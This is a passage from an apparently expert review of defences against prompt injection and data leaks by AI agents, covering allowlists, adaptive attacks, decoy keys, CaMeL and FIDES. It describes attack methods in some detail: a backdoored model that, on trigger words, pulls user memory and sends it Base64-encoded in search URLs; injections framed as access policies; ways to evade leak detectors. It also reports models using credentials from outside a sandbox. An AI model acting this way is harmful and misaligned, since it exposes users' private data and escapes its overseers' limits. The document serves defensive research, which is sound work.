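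With the allowlist in place, the model tried to leak the secret every time but never succeeded. This was certain in advance because the code required an exact match with one of four permitted domains, and the attacker's domain wasn't among them. The result is still useful because it shows the protection working on a model that had been completely fooled. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around an allowlist through a redirect on a trusted site, but they didn't test this. They also didn't report how many ordinary requests each defence would block.

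Despite its name, the "redirect detection" blocks numerical addresses, certain domain endings and any address whose path contains a word such as "steal" or "collect". The attacker's address in the paper's examples contains "collect", so an attacker could have avoided the word rule by renaming a page. None of the runs in this comparison involved a redirect.

The result for random-looking text is also doubtful. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text when the filter is on, but they don't explain how the model would detect the filter. The filter blocks long values whose entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, is above 4 bits per character. The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has about 3.85 bits per character, so the filter would have let it through.

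Defences that rely on the model's cooperation do much worse when the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose search that wasn't tailored to the defence.

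Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence. In one method, a language model writes many versions of the planted text, a program scores how close each comes to succeeding, and the model writes new versions based on the best. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences resemble the ones in the eBay experiment. Spotlighting marks text by source and tells the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack was written as an access policy, with steps that the agent supposedly had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't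 help much against this attack, because the model treats the steps as part of that request.

These attacks assume that the attacker has ample computing power and, in the automated versions, receives a score for each try. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn how it reacted, though he can often practise on his own copy of the product. The 67% in the eBay experiment came from one simple, fixed text, so a persistent attacker could probably do better against that model.

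### What one small model can show

Lan and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely. But in the public competition described earlier, attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, which suggests that at least some commercial models are less vulnerable. Lan and colleagues' experiment also favoured the attacker by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model almost no safety instructions. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would leak.

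Two of the findings should carry over better to other models. A tool call may leave no trace in the final answer, whichever model makes it. A block in code works the same way however often the model is fooled.

### A model that leaks without planted text

An attacker may also have altered the model before anyone uses it. Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack called Back-Reveal in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. The attacker retrains an open model and offers it for download as a specialist assistant. People then run it on their own machines and give it access to web search and a memory of past conversations.

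The model behaves normally until a question contains certain ordinary words. A carer might ask about donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, or somebody might mention both OBS and Twitch when asking about streaming video. The model then does the following:

1. It calls the memory tool and retrieves what it knows about the user, such as name, location and contact details.
2. It rewrites these details in a variant of Base64.
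3. It puts them in the address of what looks like an ordinary search request, sent to a server that the attacker runs as a reference source.
4. It answers the user's question, perhaps with information from that server.

Zhang and Pei tried this with three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Given 1,000 questions containing the trigger words, the models made the memory call and then the outgoing request at least 94% of the time in every configuration. When the trigger was two or more words long, they did so on at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. Their scores on a general test fell by less than 1%, so a user would have little reason to suspect them.

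The attacker's server can also steer the conversation. If it still lacks the user's home town, it might return a true statement about how internet speeds vary by region, which leads the model to ask where the user lives. Zhang and Pei tested whether common filters on retrieved text would catch such hints, and 81 to 87% got through, depending on the filter. They calculated rather than measured how much an attacker could collect over several turns, assuming that the turns are independent and that the user keeps answering.

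The user's own question sets off the theft, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help. A credential gate wouldn't help either if the user has deliberately given the assistant access to its memory. Zhang and Pei recommend but did not test an allowlist for outgoing requests, checks on what those requests contain, and a separation between tools that read memory and tools that reach the network. An allowlist would fail if the user had mistaken the attacker's server for a reference source and added it to the list.

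### Attack rates in current products

Commercial developers publish lower rates, but the figures vary greatly with the test. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that 31.5% of individual attempts to hijack a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts against the older Sonnet 4.6 succeeded. By July, the rates for Opus 5 were 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them.

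OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these because the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, reports only a robustness score, which covers only connected services and attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, covers newer models from several companies. It builds attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and allows five attempts. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the order of the last two could be due to chance. The figures include ransomware and unauthorised changes as well as data theft, so they don't measure leaks alone.

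Opus 5 also scored 10.0% on that test, compared with the 2.0% mentioned earlier for 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Each rate describes a model under particular attacks on particular tasks, so a better attack will produce a different rate.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

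1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt on Opus 5. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, and several published tests show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the tests of Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those of Opus 4.6.

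| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works on half of the tasks and works 9.4% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for a single attempt is 4.7%, as for Opus 4.5, but after 100 attempts it is only about 50%, because the attacker has succeeded on almost all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest. Variation of this kind always lowers the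 success rate relative to the formula, because the formula's curve flattens as p rises. An attacker who learns from failed attempts raises it.

Even so, the measured success rates rise substantially with repeated attempts. In the test of Opus 4.6 with safeguards on, the attacker had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

An attacker who doesn't care who his victims are can target many people. If he emails 10,000 users whose assistants each have a 0.2% chance of following the planted text, he can expect 20 victims. This average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but it assumes that the laboratory rate applies to those users.

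For a closed channel, p is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. In the eBay experiment, the model tried to leak the secret in all 30 runs with the allowlist, and a thousand more tries at the same address would also have failed. An attacker seldom gets Opus 5 to try to leak data, but if it does try and nothing else stops the request, the data leaks. The success rate also doesn't measure how much data leaks each time, which can be a whole email or, with a fixed list of links, only a few bits.

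### Decoy keys

No gate covers every channel, so a developer may also want to know when something has leaked. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) test an old way to detect leaks, which is to plant fake keys and watch for them. They keep the real keys with the program that runs the tools, as a credential broker would, and put only decoys in the model's context. A decoy has no legitimate use, so if one appears in the agent's output, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

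If some real keys do remain in the context, an attacker might take one of those instead. With m real keys, k decoys and an attacker who picks one at random, the probability of catching him is

k/(m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy that leaks. With one real key, four decoys and a β of 1%, that gives 79%. With no real keys in the context, it gives 99%. The formula fails if the attacker can tell which key is real, for example because the context names the tool that uses it.

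In a larger test, decoys caught only 30% of the attacks, but raised no false alarms. The researchers increased detection to 94%, with 1.8% false alarms, mainly by adding a classifier that examines the model's internal activity before the model writes anything. Developers who use a closed commercial model have no access to that activity.

They also tested slow leaks in 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, in which the attacker extracted a little data at a time. Decoys alone detected 6% of these attacks. A running estimate of how much had leaked detected 90%, but on average not until the ninth turn. An attacker could escape detection by finishing early or by starting a new conversation to reset the estimate.

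The system scans the text the model writes for its reader but not the arguments of tool calls, where both the eBay agent and Back-Reveal put the stolen data. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend scanning the arguments before the tool runs.

An alarm is most useful for a stolen key, which the developer can replace before the thief has done much with it. An investigator can also use the alarm to find the planted text and other users who received it. An alarm that goes off after the request has left is too late to keep the diagnosis private, and one that stops the request is in effect an outbound gate. Decoys are also awkward for this kind of data. A developer could plant a fake hospital letter in the mailbox, but the assistant might report it to the user as real, and an attacker who asks for the user's latest diagnosis may get only the genuine letter.

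### No test of both gates on the same tasks

None of these experiments compares a credential gate with an outbound gate on the same tasks. Lan and colleagues put the secret in the context in every run, so they tested limits on requests but not a broker. Chauhan and Revankar kept the real keys out of the context but didn't measure how the results change when the keys are in it. Zhang and Pei tested neither gate, and the system cards report results for the model combined with the vendor's own safeguards.

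Anthropic has measured how often its models use credentials they shouldn't when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These rates measure the models' restraint when a credential is within reach, but not how much harm a credential gate would prevent.

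A direct comparison would not be hard to build. The eBay test bed could run the same pages and planted text in four versions, varying whether the token is in the context or behind a broker and whether the network is open or restricted to a list. Each run would also need a private email in the context, and the researchers would have to count token leaks, email leaks, misuse of the mailbox and failed ordinary tasks separately. In theory, the broker should eliminate token leaks and leave the number of email leaks unchanged. An experiment could show whether that holds with a real mail provider, and how much of the user's work each control leaves unfinished.

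## Experiments with agents that track private data

A credential broker can add a token to a request, and an allowlist can check its destination, but neither tracks whether part of a web address came from the hospital's email. With information-flow control, the application tracks this by labeling data when a tool returns it, copying the labels to anything derived from that data, and checking them in code before each tool call.

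### How labels work

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues use two kinds of label. An integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", records whether an attacker could have written the data. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. One untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to him too. Once the agent has read both emails, the readers of anything it writes are

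{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The application therefore stops a reply to Marco until Alex has reviewed it, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

The reply gets this label whether or not it mentions sales, because the application can't detect which parts of the context the model used. The benefit is that if the model translates the diagnosis or converts it to Base64, the result still has the hospital email's label.

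Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for the check before a tool call:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people on its list of permitted readers.

The first rule stops planted text from triggering an action, and the second limits where private data can go if planted text triggers one anyway.

If a single label covers the whole context, the label can only get stricter, so one private email restricts every later request, as with Schneider's monitor. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping most of the data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

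### CaMeL writes the plan before it reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and in what order.
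2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables that the planning model doesn't see.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
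5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

In one example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the message would then go to the attacker. To prevent this, the developer needs a policy that blocks messages to recipients taken from untrusted text.

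For the web summary in the mailbox example, the program would open the page, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show the user the result. Only that model, which has no tools, reads the planted paragraph, and the program makes no further web request that could leak the diagnosis. CaMeL would therefore protect the diagnosis even without a policy. Policies matter when a task involves both private data and an outgoing message, such as forwarding the hospital's letter to a relative.

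### FIDES hides only what would restrict the agent

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planning model works like an ordinary agent. It makes one tool call at a time and chooses the next after getting the result, rather than writing the whole plan in advance. The application hides only the parts of a result whose labels are stricter than the context's. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner gets the amounts and dates, but a variable name replaces each description because a stranger could have written the description.

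The planner in FIDES can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it and store the answer in a new variable. The planner can also read the variable itself, but then the context takes on the variable's label, and the application may refuse later tool calls. CaMeL's planner has to write a program that covers every case in advance, while the FIDES planner can change its plan partway through if it gives up some of its tools.

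The developer can also restrict an answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. Such an answer has too little room for planted instructions, so a policy may let the planner read it and still take consequential actions.

### The mailbox example in FIDES

Suppose the developer labels the hospital's email as untrusted and readable only by the user and the hospital, and treats opening a web address as sending that address to the site's owner. Costa and colleagues' published list of policies covers posting a web page but not reading one, so they did not test the second precaution.

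1. The user asks whether anything important has arrived. The application puts the text of the hospital's email in a variable, the quarantined model summarises it, and the application shows the summary to the user. The planner has seen only variable names.
2. Later, the user asks for a summary of the web page. The planner's context is still trusted and public, so the application lets it open the page and stores the text in another variable.
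3. Normally, the quarantined model would now summarise the page. Suppose the planner opens the variable instead and follows the planted paragraph.
4. It has the quarantined model write the diagnosis into the attacker's web address. The application labels the resulting address as untrusted and readable only by the user and the hospital.
5. The planner tries to open that address. The application refuses this call, because the owner of the attacker's site isn't a permitted reader.

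The refusal depends on the label, not on either model resisting the attack. By default, FIDES labels whatever the user types as trusted and public. If the user had typed the diagnosis into the chat, the second rule wouldn't have stopped the planner from putting it in a web address. Developers can choose a stricter label for users' messages. A product with a memory would also have to store a label with each fact it remembers.

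### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attack text appears inside realistic emails and files, and a program checks what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money.

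Costa and colleagues ran each test five times with two OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Model and defence | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, one label for the whole context | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
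| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| o1, none | 70 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
| o1, one label for the whole context | 48 | 75 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES | 65 | 68 | 56 | 54 | 61 |

With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable and continue. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes, but the researchers rejected them after inspection because the benchmark sometimes counts a call as a success even though a policy blocked it.

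With o1, the loss of completed tasks is 23 percentage points when the policy checks are on, as the security guarantee requires, and only about 6 points when they are off. Costa and colleagues nevertheless call the loss modest. Part of the 23-point loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion more. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the share of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent,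 with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Planning in advance reduces task completion less for better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no policies, so these figures don't include any further reduction from restricting where data may go.

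AgentDojo's attacks are becoming too weak for this kind of comparison. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. A result of zero may also occur because the model happened to refuse the attacks. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence based on instructions in the prompt stopped every attack in one set of tests but let 1.9% through on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

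Questions to the quarantined model also add delay and use more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this but give no figures.

### Dividing the work between two agents

A developer can get some of the same protection without labels by giving one agent access to the mailbox but not the web, and another agent access to the web but not to private data. In the mailbox example, this has the same effect as starting a new context for the web page.

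This is harder if one task needs both agents. Suppose the user wants to find a clinic that treats the condition. The mail agent has to give the web agent the medical specialty and the user's town, but not the letter itself. Passing on only the fields that a task needs is called data minimisation. If code accepts only one of 40 listed specialties, that field can carry at most log2(40), or about 5.3 bits. If the field were free text, a tricked agent could write the whole diagnosis in it. Even with the list, whoever runs the clinic's website may learn that somebody is looking for a cancer specialist.

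The information that the web agent sends back is dangerous too, because it may contain planted instructions that the mail agent then follows. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. A second agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent that handled messaging. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

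CaMeL had kept the planted text away from the first two planners, but the text became part of a trusted request when it passed to the third agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send instructions and data separately. Their interpreter rejects an instruction if any of it depends on a tool's output. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks on teams using GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without a defence, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

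### Who labels the data and writes the policies

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker plants an instruction for the agent to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private and blocks the comment, which protects the keys even after the model has read them.

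The protection fails if the developer forgets to label a tool. In this release, data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so an unlabelled mail tool would leave the diagnosis unprotected. Microsoft is considering treating such data as untrusted, but that alone wouldn't mark the mail as private.

Policies can also have gaps. *The Same Zero* describes a hand-written check that looked for recipients in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool uses the fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check didn't cover them.

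Developers don't have to write every policy from scratch. Costa and colleagues used three general policies for 27 tools, and Microsoft suggests deriving others from tools' existing descriptions. For example, a tool that reads from the open internet could accept only public data in its requests, which would cover the web address in the mailbox example. GitHub's connector for agents can now label content from private projects as private and trusted, and content from public ones as untrusted. Trusting everything in private projects seems optimistic, since an employee may have pasted in a stranger's text.

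CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's whole program against policies before the program runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can try again before the agent has called any tool. The check may reject some safe programs because it covers every possible number of loop repetitions. A language model can help translate a rule from ordinary English, but somebody still has to decide what the rule should be.

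### How often a person still has to approve

Many products would ask the user about a forbidden call instead of refusing it. Labels let the dialog show where the data came from, such as the hospital's email, and who would gain access to it.

Labels can also make some requests for confirmation unnecessary. One policy that Costa and colleagues tested lets private data go to a new reader if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it. If the user asks the assistant to send the diagnosis to his sister, the assistant can send it without asking him to confirm.

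Microsoft expects such a system to ask for approval only when it really matters, but gives no figures on how often it would ask. Too many requests would bring back approval fatigue. The tests of FIDES suggest requests could be fairly frequent, since some of the tasks it failed to complete would have become approval requests in a product. Once the context contains untrusted text, the Agent Framework treats everything later in the run as untrusted too, unless the developer removes that text.

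*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a more selective check. Ordinary code tracks every private record that may have influenced a message. A checker then compares the message with those records, looking for copied text, paraphrases and coded references. This could let an agent send a harmless message after reading something private. But the checker works from a prompt, so it is presumably also a language model and can make mistakes.

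### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent sometimes has to read the data before it can choose its next step. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL's planner can write alternative branches into its program, but it can't add a step that it didn't foresee. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks in their tests to this restriction.

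Other defences also have trouble with such tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five on a benchmark with more tasks of this kind. Meta SecAlign did best, but completed only 53.4% of them, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

Restricted answers solve part of the problem. If the user asks the assistant to add meeting requests from email to the calendar, the planner in FIDES needs only a yes or no about each email. The quarantined model can then extract the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives the agent more freedom by letting the model that reads untrusted text call tools itself, while the labels limit which calls it can make afterwards.

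Restricted answers help much less if the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says. The sender's instructions are then part of the task, and the assistant can't use labels to tell a reasonable instruction from a malicious one in the same email.

### Leaks through the choice of calls

Labels follow data from one value to another, but an agent's choice of what to do can also reveal information. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL. Their example program sets a variable called "rich" to false unless the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL updates a variable's label only in branches that run, so when the program skips that branch, "rich" remains public even though its value depends on the balance. If the program then sends an email only when "rich" is true, the recipient learns something about the balance. An attacker would normally find this hard to exploit,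 because CaMeL's planner doesn't read his text and he can't write the program for it.

They found another leak, in the code that restarts CaMeL after a failure. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the entire secret. The version built by Peters-Gill and colleagues doesn't retry.

FIDES has a similar weakness if the developer exempts short answers from the rule about permitted readers. An attacker with one page per medical condition needs only the condition's name, which is a short answer. A developer can avoid this by treating short answers as free of planted instructions but still private. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers.

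Even without this exemption, FIDES doesn't prevent someone who can observe the agent's tool calls from learning something from their order. Its guarantee doesn't cover the timing of the calls either. Costa and colleagues accept leaks through the order of calls because preventing them would essentially mean blocking every call an outsider could observe once the agent had read anything private.
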